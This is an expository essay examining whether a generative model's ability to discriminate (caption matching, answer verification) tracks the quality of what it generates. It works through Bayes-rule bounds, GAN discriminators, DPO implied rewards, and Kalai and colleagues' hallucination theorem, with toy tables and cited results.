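# Does a Generative Model's Ability to Discriminate Track the Quality of What It Generates, and What Follows for Alignment?

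## What is the link said to be?

A generative model is a statistical model of how data are distributed, which people use to produce new data. Stable Diffusion, for example, turns a written prompt into a picture, and a large language model continues a text. A discriminative task asks for a choice or verdict on existing items, such as which caption fits a picture or whether an answer is right. A single model can do both kinds of task, and it seems plausible that skill at one goes with skill at the other. The human case is ambiguous. Someone who cannot see that a drawing's perspective is wrong is unlikely to draw perspective well, but many good critics cannot draw.

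Qu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Discriminative Probing and Tuning for Text-to-Image Generation* that text-to-image models' "discriminative abilities may reflect their text-image alignment proficiency during generation". If so, a model that is better at telling which picture fits a caption should also generate pictures that fit their captions better.

Qu and colleagues wanted to fix mismatches between prompts and the pictures generated from them. They give three prompts that Stable Diffusion 2.1 got wrong. It got the attributes wrong for "A blue bird and a brown bowl", the count wrong for "Five pandas are eating bamboo", and the relation between objects wrong for a white horse looking through the window of a tall brick building. A picture can contain every object in the prompt and still fail in one of these ways. They therefore argue that a model is more likely to get the meaning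 right if it can tell apart two pictures that differ only slightly in how well they fit the prompt.

Qu and colleagues motivate their proposal by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Taken strictly, the remark implies that whoever understands can also create, which the proposal needs because it tries to raise understanding in the hope that drawing will improve. But the remark also allows for a creator who understands nothing, and Qu and colleagues cite contrary work of that kind, on the "generative AI paradox" that Peter West and colleagues described in language models. In Qu and colleagues' paper, "understanding" means only success at two discriminative tasks: matching pictures with captions, and finding the object that a phrase such as "the boy sitting in the middle" picks out.

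Qu and colleagues also use "alignment" in a narrow sense. They mean text-image alignment, which is whether a generated picture shows what the prompt says. In AI safety, the word usually has a much broader meaning, which is whether a model's behaviour is what its users and developers want. A model that draws a forgery exactly as prompted succeeds at text-image alignment but may be doing something its developers never wanted. Qu and colleagues make no claim about the broader sense. Discrimination still matters to it, because developers who let a model judge outputs during training depend on the quality of those judgements.

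### One table, two readings

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates the relation between generating and discriminating. Suppose there are only two captions and three pictures, and a model assigns a probability to every pairing.

| | Picture A: blue bird, brown bowl | Picture B: brown bird, blue bowl | Picture C: blue bird, blue bowl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A blue bird and a brown bowl" | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
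| "A brown bird and a blue bowl" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

This is the joint distribution p(x, c), with x for the picture and c for the caption. To generate, fix a row and divide by the row's total, which gives p(x | c). For the first caption the result is 0.50 for picture A, 0.10 for B and 0.40 for C. To discriminate, fix a column and divide by the column's total, which gives p(c | x). Given picture A, the first caption has probability 0.30/0.32, about 0.94. Given picture B, the second caption has 0.30/0.36, about 0.83. Bayes' rule connects the two readings:

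p(c | x) = p(x | c) p(c) / p(x)

So both abilities come out of the same six numbers, and yet they do not look equally good. The model picks the right caption for A and for B. Asked to draw a blue bird and a brown bowl, it gets the picture right only half the time, and in most of its failures the bird is right and only the bowl has the wrong colour. Choosing a caption only requires the right row to win within a column, whereas a sampler pays for every bit of probability that sits on a wrong picture. (Picture C fits neither caption, but a forced choice still gives the first one 0.75.)

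A purely discriminative model learns only the column fractions, p(c | x). It doesn't learn how common each picture is, so nobody can sample pictures from it. A text-to-image model learns the rows, p(x | c), but not the caption probabilities, p(c). Using it as a classifier requires getting p(c) from elsewhere, usually by treating all captions as equally likely.

The standard reference for this contrast is *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001), though statisticians were comparing such pairs by 1975. The paper compares naive Bayes with logistic regression. Naive Bayes models p(x, y), for inputs x and a label y, and makes the simplifying assumption that the input features are independent within each class. Logistic regression fits p(y | x) directly. Both draw linear boundaries, and with unlimited data logistic regression converges to the best one, so naive Bayes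 cannot beat it. But naive Bayes can get near its limit with on the order of log n examples, for n features, while logistic regression needs on the order of n. The generative classifier should therefore lead on small samples and lose the lead as the sample grows. Ng and Jordan found roughly that pattern on 15 datasets, except for a few, mostly small, on which logistic regression never caught up. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory to many classes and found that naive Bayes also converged faster on features from pre-trained vision models.

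These papers do not test the proposal about image generators. Naive Bayes and logistic regression are both classifiers, and the papers score both by classification error, without examining samples from the naive Bayes model.

### Three claims under one name

The claim that generation and discrimination are linked can mean several things, and evidence for one version may not support another.

One version of the claim is that, across models, those that generate better also discriminate better. Testing this requires many models, each scored on both abilities. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that either ability helps the other, since a larger network and more training data could raise both scores. Whether the link holds may also depend on the task. When Qu and colleagues compared their tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, the newer one was clearly better at matching pictures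 with captions but, if anything, slightly worse at locating objects.

Another version of the link concerns a single model's individual outputs. It holds that the model judges its good outputs favourably and its bad ones unfavourably. A model could outscore every rival on both generation and discrimination benchmarks and still fail this test, because the mistakes it makes may be the ones it cannot detect. It is also not enough for a model's verdicts to agree with its outputs, since a model that approves everything it writes is always consistent, but its approval carries no information about quality.

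The last version is the causal claim that training one ability improves the other. It has the most practical importance in Qu and colleagues' paper, which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on discriminative tasks and reports images that fit their prompts better. But the paper's word "reflect" describes a correlation between models, which size and data could explain even if the training does nothing. The training could also work when the correlation is weak, for instance because the discriminative data happen to cover counting and colour better than the original training data did.

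### Likelihoods, questions and probes

All of these claims need a measure of discrimination, and there are three common ones.

A likelihood readout compares the probabilities that the generative model assigns to the options, with no further training. For a language model, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. In prompted judgement, researchers ask the model a question such as "Is this answer correct?" and use either its reply or the probability it assigns to the word "True". A trained probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to the model's internal activations, using examples they have marked as right or wrong.

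Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ran all three on the same language models. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. These are the scores they obtained from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model:

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood readout | Prompted judgement | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
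| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The last row counts the pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct one scores higher. By that count, the model does worse than chance, slightly better than chance, or perfectly, depending on the scoring method. Across about 1,700 questions and three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompted judgement did better than likelihood in every setting, and the probe did better than both. The probe's relative advantage over the best of the other methods averaged 40%, but ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma.

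Part of the explanation is that a language model writes by sampling from these same probabilities, so an answer with a high likelihood is by definition one it tends to write. ("Volvo Buses" never came up in 1,000 samples.) A study that measures discrimination by likelihood and finds that it tracks generation has therefore partly measured the same thing twice.

Likelihood also depends on things unrelated to correctness. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on where the emphasis in a sentence belongs. Asked "Who did Phil give a book to?", an English speaker would say "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", not "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator". All 17 models assigned the right version the higher likelihood more often than chance. In the smaller models, comparing likelihoods clearly beat prompting the model to choose the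 better sentence, but in the larger Gemma 4 models, prompting worked far better. Pasternak attributes this to models seldom using capitals or boldface for emphasis unprompted, which makes both versions improbable as output and the comparison noisy. When he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which no model would be inclined to write, likelihood comparison lost proportionally more accuracy than prompting did, as his explanation predicts.

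Prompting has its own weakness, because the model must interpret the question as well as judge the matter it asks about. Hu and Levy (2023) found in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that prompted judgements of language were generally worse than direct probabilities. They warned against concluding from a poor prompted result that a model lacks the knowledge. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, attributed the shortfall to this extra demand, which affects small models most.

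Sometimes the failure is mostly a misplaced cut-off between YES and NO. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet when one valid and one invalid conclusion were chosen at random, the model preferred YES to NO by a larger margin for the valid one about 89% of the time. A probe reached 96%. The model's margins were all on the YES side of the cut-off, and moving the cut-off, a single number, raised accuracy to 81%.

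The Volvo scores have the same feature. With a cut-off of one half, prompted judgement would accept both BMW and BMW Group, and the probe would reject every answer on the list, although it orders them perfectly. But a bad cut-off cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because they scored only the order of the answers.

The probe itself could be misleading, because it is a second model, trained on labels that people supply, and may pick up on things the first model never uses. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten surface features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as a probe does. This is a reason to be cautious about large claims of hidden knowledge, though perhaps less so for Gekhman and colleagues' test, which ranks short rival answers to one question.

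Stable Diffusion outputs pictures and cannot answer questions in words, so for image generators like it the available measures are likelihoods and probes. These also disagree. On a matching test with a chance score of 25%, Qu and colleagues list Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 34.6% for choosing the caption and 24.1% for choosing the picture with a likelihood method. With their own trained probe on the same frozen model, the scores are 42.3% and 34.8%. Depending on the method, the model has either no ability to choose the right picture or a modest one. The probe is a small transformer trained on tens of thousands of captioned photographs, so some of the difference may come from what the probe itself learned.

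## Why should good generation bring good discrimination?

Since the measurements depend so much on the method, it helps to know the mathematical predictions before looking at more measurements. Four results are relevant, but they support different conclusions, and all rest on assumptions that real models only partly meet.

### Bayes' rule with an imperfect model

If a model has the joint distribution p(x, c) of pictures and captions exactly right, its column fractions are the true p(c | x). The largest fraction in a column then marks the caption most likely to be right for that picture, and no classifier can do better on average than one that chooses that caption. Any remaining error, called the Bayes risk, comes from pictures that go with more than one caption. Perfect generation therefore guarantees the best possible discrimination on text-image alignment.

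No real model is exact. A classifier that applies the same procedure to estimated probabilities is called a plug-in rule, and its excess error is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the Bayes risk. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007) studies how quickly excess error can shrink as data accumulate. In *PAC Classification based on PAC Estimates of Label Class Distributions*, Palmer and Goldberg bounded a classifier's risk in terms of the quality of the estimated distributions it uses. A short derivation gives a similar bound for the joint distribution.

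Let p be the true distribution and p̂ the model's. For a picture x, let c* be the best caption under p and ĉ the caption with the highest probability under p̂. The excess error is

Σₓ [p(x, c*) − p(x, ĉ)]

By the choice of ĉ, p̂(x, ĉ) is at least as large as p̂(x, c*). Adding their difference to each term can therefore only increase the sum, which gives

excess error ≤ Σₓ { [p(x, c*) − p̂(x, c*)] + [p̂(x, ĉ) − p(x, ĉ)] }

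Each square bracket is now the model's mistake in one cell of the table. If c* and ĉ differ, the brackets concern different cells, and if they are the same caption, the brackets cancel. The total therefore cannot exceed the sum of |p − p̂| over all cells. Half of that sum is the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), then brings in the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖p̂), the average of log(p/p̂) over true data:

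excess error ≤ 2·TV(p, p̂) ≤ √(2·KL(p‖p̂))

The divergence is the natural quantity to use because fitting a model by maximum likelihood amounts to reducing it. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At KL = 0.02 nats, the bound is √0.04 = 0.2, so if the best possible classifier errs on 5% of pictures, the model errs on at most 25%. At KL = 50 nats, the bound is √100 = 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches half a nat. *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a New Divergence Measure* (2014) notes that Pinsker-type inequalities have this drawback because the divergence can grow without limit while the total variation distance cannot.

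Even a good model can have a divergence of 50 nats, because divergence adds up along a sequence. A language model that is off by 0.1 nats per token, which means its probability for the true next token is typically about 10% too low, reaches 50 nats after 500 tokens. The guarantee is therefore useful for short answers and toy tables but not for essays or photographs.

That doesn't mean that discrimination is poor at 50 nats. The divergence splits into two parts:

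KL(p(x, c)‖p̂(x, c)) = KL(p(x)‖p̂(x)) + average over x of KL(p(c | x)‖p̂(c | x))

Only the last term matters for choosing a caption. The same derivation, applied column by column, bounds the excess error by the square root of twice that term. A model could be 50 nats off because it gets the texture of fur slightly wrong and still choose captions perfectly. But we can't tell from the total how much of the error is in each term.

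The bound is loose even for small tables. Suppose the true data for the earlier toy model of the bird and the bowl pair each caption only with its own picture, with probabilities 0.60 and 0.40. The total variation distance is then 0.40 and the divergence about 0.53 nats, so the two versions of the bound are 0.80 and 1.03. The actual excess error is zero, because the model picks the right caption for both pictures.

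Part of the reason is that wrong verdicts tend to occur where they add little error. With two captions, let η be the true probability of the first one given the picture. A wrong verdict adds |2η − 1| to the excess error, an identity that *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses in its proofs. If η is 0.55, a small mistake in p̂ can flip the verdict, but this adds only 0.1 to the excess error. If η is 0.95, a flip would add 0.9, but only a much larger mistake would cause one.

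The argument shows that good generation brings good discrimination, but the toy model's wrong pictures show that the reverse need not hold. The guarantee is also only an average over pictures and captions drawn from the true distribution. A model can be close to that distribution overall and still be far from it on every item in a test built from rare or deliberately confusing pairs, as tests of text-image alignment often are.

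### Telling real from generated

Generative adversarial networks are the best-known case of a generator and a discriminator in one system, and at first sight they point the other way. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples such as pictures. The discriminator receives a picture x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the training data and not from the generator. With p for the distribution of the data and q for that of the generator, training adjusts the discriminator to maximise

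E over p of [log D(x)] + E over q of [log(1 − D(x))]

and the generator to minimise it. For any single x, the discriminator's part of the problem is to maximise p(x) log D + q(x) log(1 − D). Setting the derivative to zero gives p(x)/D = q(x)/(1 − D), and therefore

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If the generator is perfect, q equals p and the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every picture it could be shown. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, who could only guess if the counterfeits were perfect. They also proved the converse, that q equals p if D* outputs 1/2 for every such picture. With D*, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that is zero only when the distributions are identical.

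The best discriminator facing an even mixture of real and generated items is wrong with probability ½(1 − TV(p, q)). For the toy model, where the distance is 0.40, that is 30% of the time, and the figure rises to 50% as the model improves. *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) treats this link between total variation distance and Bayes risk more generally. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* uses it to audit generated data, measuring how far the generator is from the true distribution by how well a trained classifier separates real items from generated ones.

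So better generation makes it harder to tell real pictures from generated ones. This is consistent with the argument from Bayes' rule, which is about a different task, telling valid from invalid. Suppose 0.1% of the training pictures carry a wrong caption of a certain kind, and the generator reproduces them at the same rate. The ideal discriminator's score, D*, is 1/2 for those pictures. Suppose also that some flawless type of picture makes up 1% of the data but 3% of the generator's output. D* is then 0.25 for that type. The flawless pictures score lower than the miscaptioned ones because the generator overproduces them.

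The two tasks are more alike if the training data contain no errors. Then p is zero for every invalid picture, and D* is zero for every invalid picture that the generator still produces. But once the generator stops producing them, q is zero too, and the formula for D* gives 0/0. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that the discriminator needn't be defined on items that neither source produces. So when generation is perfect, the theory doesn't constrain the discriminator's output on invalid pictures.

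The theory does support an inference from discrimination to generation. Rearranging the formula gives p = q·D*/(1 − D*) wherever q is positive. Anyone with a generator and its ideal discriminator could therefore recover the data distribution by weighting each sample by D*/(1 − D*), except for real items that the generator never produces. But the discriminator is a separate network whose outputs contain information the generator lacks, so this doesn't imply that the generator could produce those outputs itself. The proofs also assume that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator is optimal at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments alternated single training steps for the two networks, which keeps the discriminator only roughly near its optimum.

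### Rewards implied by probabilities

The next argument concerns language models and alignment with human intentions. Developers commonly collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model, r(c, y), which scores an answer y to a prompt c. They then train the language model π for high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, π_ref:

maximise E[r(c, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

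The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the fact that this problem has an exact solution. For each prompt, define

π*(y | c) = π_ref(y | c)·exp(r(c, y)/β) / Z(c)

where Z(c) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z(c) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, when π = π*. So π* is the optimum. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

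r(c, y) = β log [π*(y | c) / π_ref(y | c)] + β log Z(c)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Only that difference matters in the usual model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, where the probability that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)) and d is the first reward minus the second. A tuned language model and its starting point therefore define a scoring rule for answers. Rafailov and colleagues train the language model directly as a classifier of preferred and rejected answers, with β log(π/π_ref) as the score, so they don't need a separate reward model.

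This score can rank answers differently from the likelihood readout. Suppose tuning raises the probability of one answer from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of another from 0.01 to 0.04. The first answer is still far more likely, but the second has the higher implied reward because its probability quadrupled. With β = 0.5, the implied probability that people prefer the second answer is about 62%.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model has such a representation, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. We can therefore derive an optimal generator from a reward, or a reward from a generator. This is true even of bad models. If developers tuned a model on labels assigned by coin toss, the formula would still yield a reward for which that model is optimal. The identity guarantees that the generator and its implied judge fit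 each other, but the judge's quality depends on the human choices that went into training and on how well the result carries over to new answers, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, made a bolder claim: that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward, which nobody needs preference data to extract. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a reward from the behaviour of an expert, on the assumption that the expert pursues it well. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text. Let Q(s, a) score each possible next token a, given the text s so far, by the total reward to be had from there on. The method that Li and colleagues adopt looks for the Q that maximises, summed over the training text,

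Q(s, a) − α log Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

where the sum inside the logarithm runs over all possible tokens a′, and α is a positive constant. This expression is α times the log-probability of token a in a language model whose raw scores, or logits, are Q. Maximising it is therefore the same thing as ordinary next-token training, and the logits of a trained model are a solution. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives a matching equivalence for supervised fine-tuning.

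Write V(s) for the term that begins with α log. The reward for a single token is Q(s, a) − V(s′), where s′ is the text after adding the token, and this equals α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′). Over a complete answer, the V terms cancel except for the first one:

reward of y = α log π(y | c) + V(c)

V(c) depends only on the prompt, so the extracted reward ranks answers to the same prompt by their probability, just as the likelihood readout does. It would therefore repeat Gemma's mistake about the Volvo B58 and score BMW above Volvo. Li and colleagues point out that prompted judgement is a special case of the same formula, in which the prompt includes the answer and a question about whether it is correct, and the "response" is "Yes".

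The derivation is correct, but its conclusion depends mainly on the assumption that experts write better answers more often, with log-probabilities that rise in proportion to quality. In the introduction to *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues describe a case where that fails. If half of all people believe a common misconception, a model of what people write should produce it about half the time, though no developer wants that. The extracted reward would score the misconception as highly as the truth.

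Li and colleagues also bound the error of the extracted reward. If the log-probability of every token is within ε of the expert's, then for answers of H tokens the inferred preference probability is within αHε/2 of the true one. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 for a 10-token answer and 2.5 for a 500-token answer. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the second bound is uninformative, as with the bound from Bayes' rule. They report that the reward picks the preferred response about 70% of the time on one benchmark, so it can be more accurate than the bound guarantees.

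Li and colleagues further argue that training a model on its own extracted reward improves it, because the worst-case shortfall then grows in proportion to H instead of H². But the most probable response maximises this reward, and that response may well be bland. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) analyses the resulting "triviality bias" in open-ended writing and proposes a correction. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a model could reinforce falsehoods that fit the patterns it has learned. They also show that the procedure works only once, because the new model is already optimal for the reward it was trained on.

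### The Is-It-Valid theorem

None of these arguments directly addresses whether a model's answer is valid, which is what matters most to someone reading it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from the premise that generating a valid answer is in a sense harder than recognising one, because a generator has to avoid every invalid candidate at once.

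For each prompt c, Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of plausible responses, divided into a set V_c of valid ones and a set E_c of errors. If the prompt asks for someone's birthday in a fixed format, there are two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 errors. They also assume that the training data contain only valid responses. This makes the model's task easier, and they expect higher error rates with realistic data. The generation error, err, is the probability that the model answers a randomly drawn prompt with an error.

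In the Is-It-Valid task, half of the items are prompts with responses from the training distribution, and half are prompts with a wrong response picked uniformly at random from E_c. The task is to label each item as valid or not. Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier by accepting a response y when

p̂(y | c) > 1 / min|E_c|

and rejecting it otherwise. The minimum is over prompts, so for birthdays the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27%. The share of items that this classifier gets wrong is err_iiv.

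One more quantity is needed. Let A be the set of all prompt–response pairs that the classifier accepts. Then δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)| is the gap between how often the model's own responses fall in A and how often responses in the training distribution do. It measures calibration, though only at a single cut-off. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − max|V_c| / min|E_c| − δ

The proof looks at the two kinds of misclassification separately. Write K for min|E_c| and k for max|V_c|.

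- If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error, given the prompt, with probability above 1/K. The same error turns up in the Is-It-Valid test with probability at most 1/(2K), because random errors make up half the test and are spread over at least K possibilities. So accepted errors contribute at least twice as much to err as they do to err_iiv.
- If the classifier rejects a valid response, the model gives that response a probability of at most 1/K. Let B be the set of all rejected pairs. Since the training data are all valid and make up half the test, rejected valid responses contribute p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model's own responses fall in B with probability at least p(B) − δ, by the definition of δ. Valid responses can account for at most k/K of that, as there are at most k of them per prompt, each with probability at most 1/K. The rest must be errors, so rejected errors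 contribute at least p(B) − δ − k/K to err.

Adding the two contributions gives the theorem. For birthdays, k/K is 2/364, or about 0.005. If the classifier based on the model's probabilities is wrong on a quarter of the items and δ is 0.02, then err, the rate at which the model generates wrong birthdays, is at least 0.50 − 0.005 − 0.02, or about 0.47.

The theorem can also be used to argue that good generation brings good discrimination. If err is 0.02 and δ is again 0.02, then err_iiv is at most (0.02 + 0.005 + 0.02)/2, or about 0.023. This bound is low when the error rate and δ are low and there are many more possible errors than valid responses. Unlike the bound from Bayes' rule, it doesn't require the model to be close to the true distribution in every detail, so it can still be low when the divergence is 50 nats.

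That last condition excludes true-or-false questions, for which k/K is at least 1 and the theorem gives no useful bound. For prompts with exactly one valid response among C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that err is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the error of the best classifier obtainable by thresholding a model of the same type. This bound has no δ term. Their example is a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after the same sentence with "He", because the last two words are identical. The best threshold classifier is therefore wrong half the time, and since C is 2, the bound implies that the generator is wrong at least half the time too.

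### Why calibration matters, and facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They consider multiplying a trained model's probability of every accepted response by a number s, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the training loss with respect to s is p̂(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slight change in s would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. Any network flexible enough to make that adjustment should end up with a small δ.

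When δ is small, the theorem predicts the error rate on facts that follow no pattern. Suppose the right answer to each prompt is random and independent of the others, as is roughly true of birthdays. For a prompt that never appeared in training, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the right answer, so its classifier is wrong half the time on average. The theorem doubles the classifier's error rate, so err is about the share of prompts whose answers were missing from the training data.

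Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate them: the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

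err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear once, err is at least about 0.18 − δ. This lower bound is close to the best possible for a calibrated model, because an algorithm that memorises every answer in the training data, and otherwise guesses or answers "I don't know" at the same rates as the data, has δ = 0 and an error rate of at most about 0.20. The bound is only useful with a lot of data. With 10,000 examples, the square-root term is about 0.9, which puts the lower bound below zero.

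### What the theorem leaves open

Some hypothetical models of a single birthday question show the theorem's limits. The training data for each model always give the right date.

| Model | Generation error (err) | Is-It-Valid error (err_iiv) | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the right date | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 0 |
| Guesses evenly among 365 dates | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 |
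| Right date 10%, one particular wrong date 90% | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0 | below 0 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | below 0 |

The even guesser shows where the factor of two comes from. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the cut-off, so the classifier rejects everything. That is correct for the random errors but wrong for the valid answers, which make up half the test. Without having learned anything, the classifier is therefore wrong half the time, while the generator is wrong almost every time, or about twice as often.

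The model with a favourite wrong date is the clearest evidence that good discrimination doesn't imply good generation. It classifies almost perfectly, with δ = 0, but nine in ten of its answers are wrong. The right date and the favourite error both lie above the cut-off, so the classifier accepts both. That error is only one of the 364 wrong dates in the test, so accepting it barely lowers the classifier's accuracy. The theorem uses calibration at only this one cut-off. A stricter measure would expose the problem, because it would require dates given a 90% probability to be right about 90% of the time.

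This also limits what the theorem implies for users trying to catch a model's mistakes. Its classifier judges an answer by the probability the model gives it, and is tested on random errors. Users see the errors that the model gives high probability, such as BMW for the Volvo B58, which this classifier is least able to reject. The theorem doesn't cover prompted judgement or trained probes, which could do better or worse on the same answers.

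The model that always says "I don't know" never makes an error, but its probabilities are useless for recognising a right birthday. The theorem allows this because the model's δ is 1. This case is extreme, but later training can push real models in the same direction. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. They therefore describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained, and blame their persistence in later models partly on benchmarks that reward guessing. A larger δ also weakens the inference from good generation to good discrimination. If δ rises to 0.3, a birthday model with a generation error of 0.02 could have an Is-It-Valid error as high as 0.16, compared with a limit of 0.023 for the calibrated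 model.

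## How can a model generate well and discriminate badly?

The argument from Bayes' rule applies only to a model whose probabilities are close to the true ones, and a model can draw or write well without such probabilities. The argument also implies good verdicts only on average over items from the true distribution, and tests often use other items. Finally, it leaves out the memory and computation that a verdict requires. Each of these gaps allows a model to generate well and judge badly, and some also allow the reverse.

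### A label is worth very few bits

When the data are pictures, only a tiny part of a model's divergence matters for choosing a caption. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so encoding it at 3 bits per number takes 9,216 bits. If it belongs to one of ten equally common classes, encoding the class takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is 0.04% of the total. A model that gave every class a probability of one tenth, whatever the picture, would lose only those 3.3 bits, and could make up for them by predicting the texture of grass slightly better.

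Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) made and tested this argument in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. They used flow models, which turn a picture into simple random noise by reversible steps and so give exact likelihoods. They trained the models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as dogs and trucks. To classify a picture, they computed its likelihood under each class and applied Bayes' rule.

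| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per number | MNIST accuracy | MNIST bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 | 96.9% | 0.95 |
| Extra term for classification | 83.2% | 3.54 | 99.0% | 1.10 |
| Class kept in a separate part of the model | 84.0% | 3.53 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

Fewer bits mean a better likelihood, so on both datasets the best model of the data was the worst classifier. On CIFAR-10, the model in the last row is 27 points more accurate than the one in the first, but it uses 0.06 more bits per number, or about 180 more per picture. Knowing the class perfectly saves only 3.3 bits per picture compared with an even guess, so training for likelihood alone would favour the worse classifier. A confidently wrong guess can add much more than 3.3 bits, so such training discourages overconfidence but does little to encourage learning the classes. However,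 Fetaya and colleagues measured only likelihood, not how good the generated pictures looked.

Even the better classifiers couldn't use likelihood to test whether a label fits. A model needs a margin of only about 20 bits over each rival to be 99.999% sure of the right class among ten, but the likelihoods of whole pictures vary by far more, so a truck labeled "dog" doesn't stand out as improbable. The picture's own contribution to the likelihood cancels when a model compares captions for one picture, but not when it compares pictures for one caption. This may be part of why Stable Diffusion 2.1 did worse at choosing pictures than at choosing captions in the matching test of Qu and colleagues.

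Fetaya and colleagues blamed the irrelevant detail in photographs, and tested this by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey versions of CIFAR-10 photographs. Classification accuracy remained high, at 98%, but the number of bits needed to encode each pixel value rose from 1.10 to 4.58. They then blended pairs of real pictures from different classes, which should produce images that belong to neither class. With plain digits, only 0.5% of pairs had every blend pass the model's likelihood test for real pictures. With CIFAR-10, every pair did, and the results for digits on photographic backgrounds were similar.

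They also proved that a tiny divergence doesn't protect a classifier against an adversary. Suppose that 99.9% of class A items lie in a thin shell around a ball, and the other 0.1% lie inside the ball. Class B items lie far away, except for one in a million, which is also inside the ball. The model represents class B exactly but spreads class A evenly over the ball and shell. With 3,072 dimensions and a shell 1% as thick as the ball's radius, almost all the volume is in the shell. The model therefore gives class A almost no probability inside the ball and assigns everything there to B, even though A items actually outnumber B items there by 1,000 to 1.

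The divergence is about 0.011 nats and the excess error is only 0.05%, within the plug-in bound of 15%, but that bound doesn't cover items that an adversary picks. Nearly half of all items are A items in the shell, and an adversary can push any of them into the ball by moving it 1% of the radius. The model then misclassifies the item with great confidence and assigns it a higher likelihood than before, so a filter for improbable inputs wouldn't catch it.

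### High likelihood and good samples

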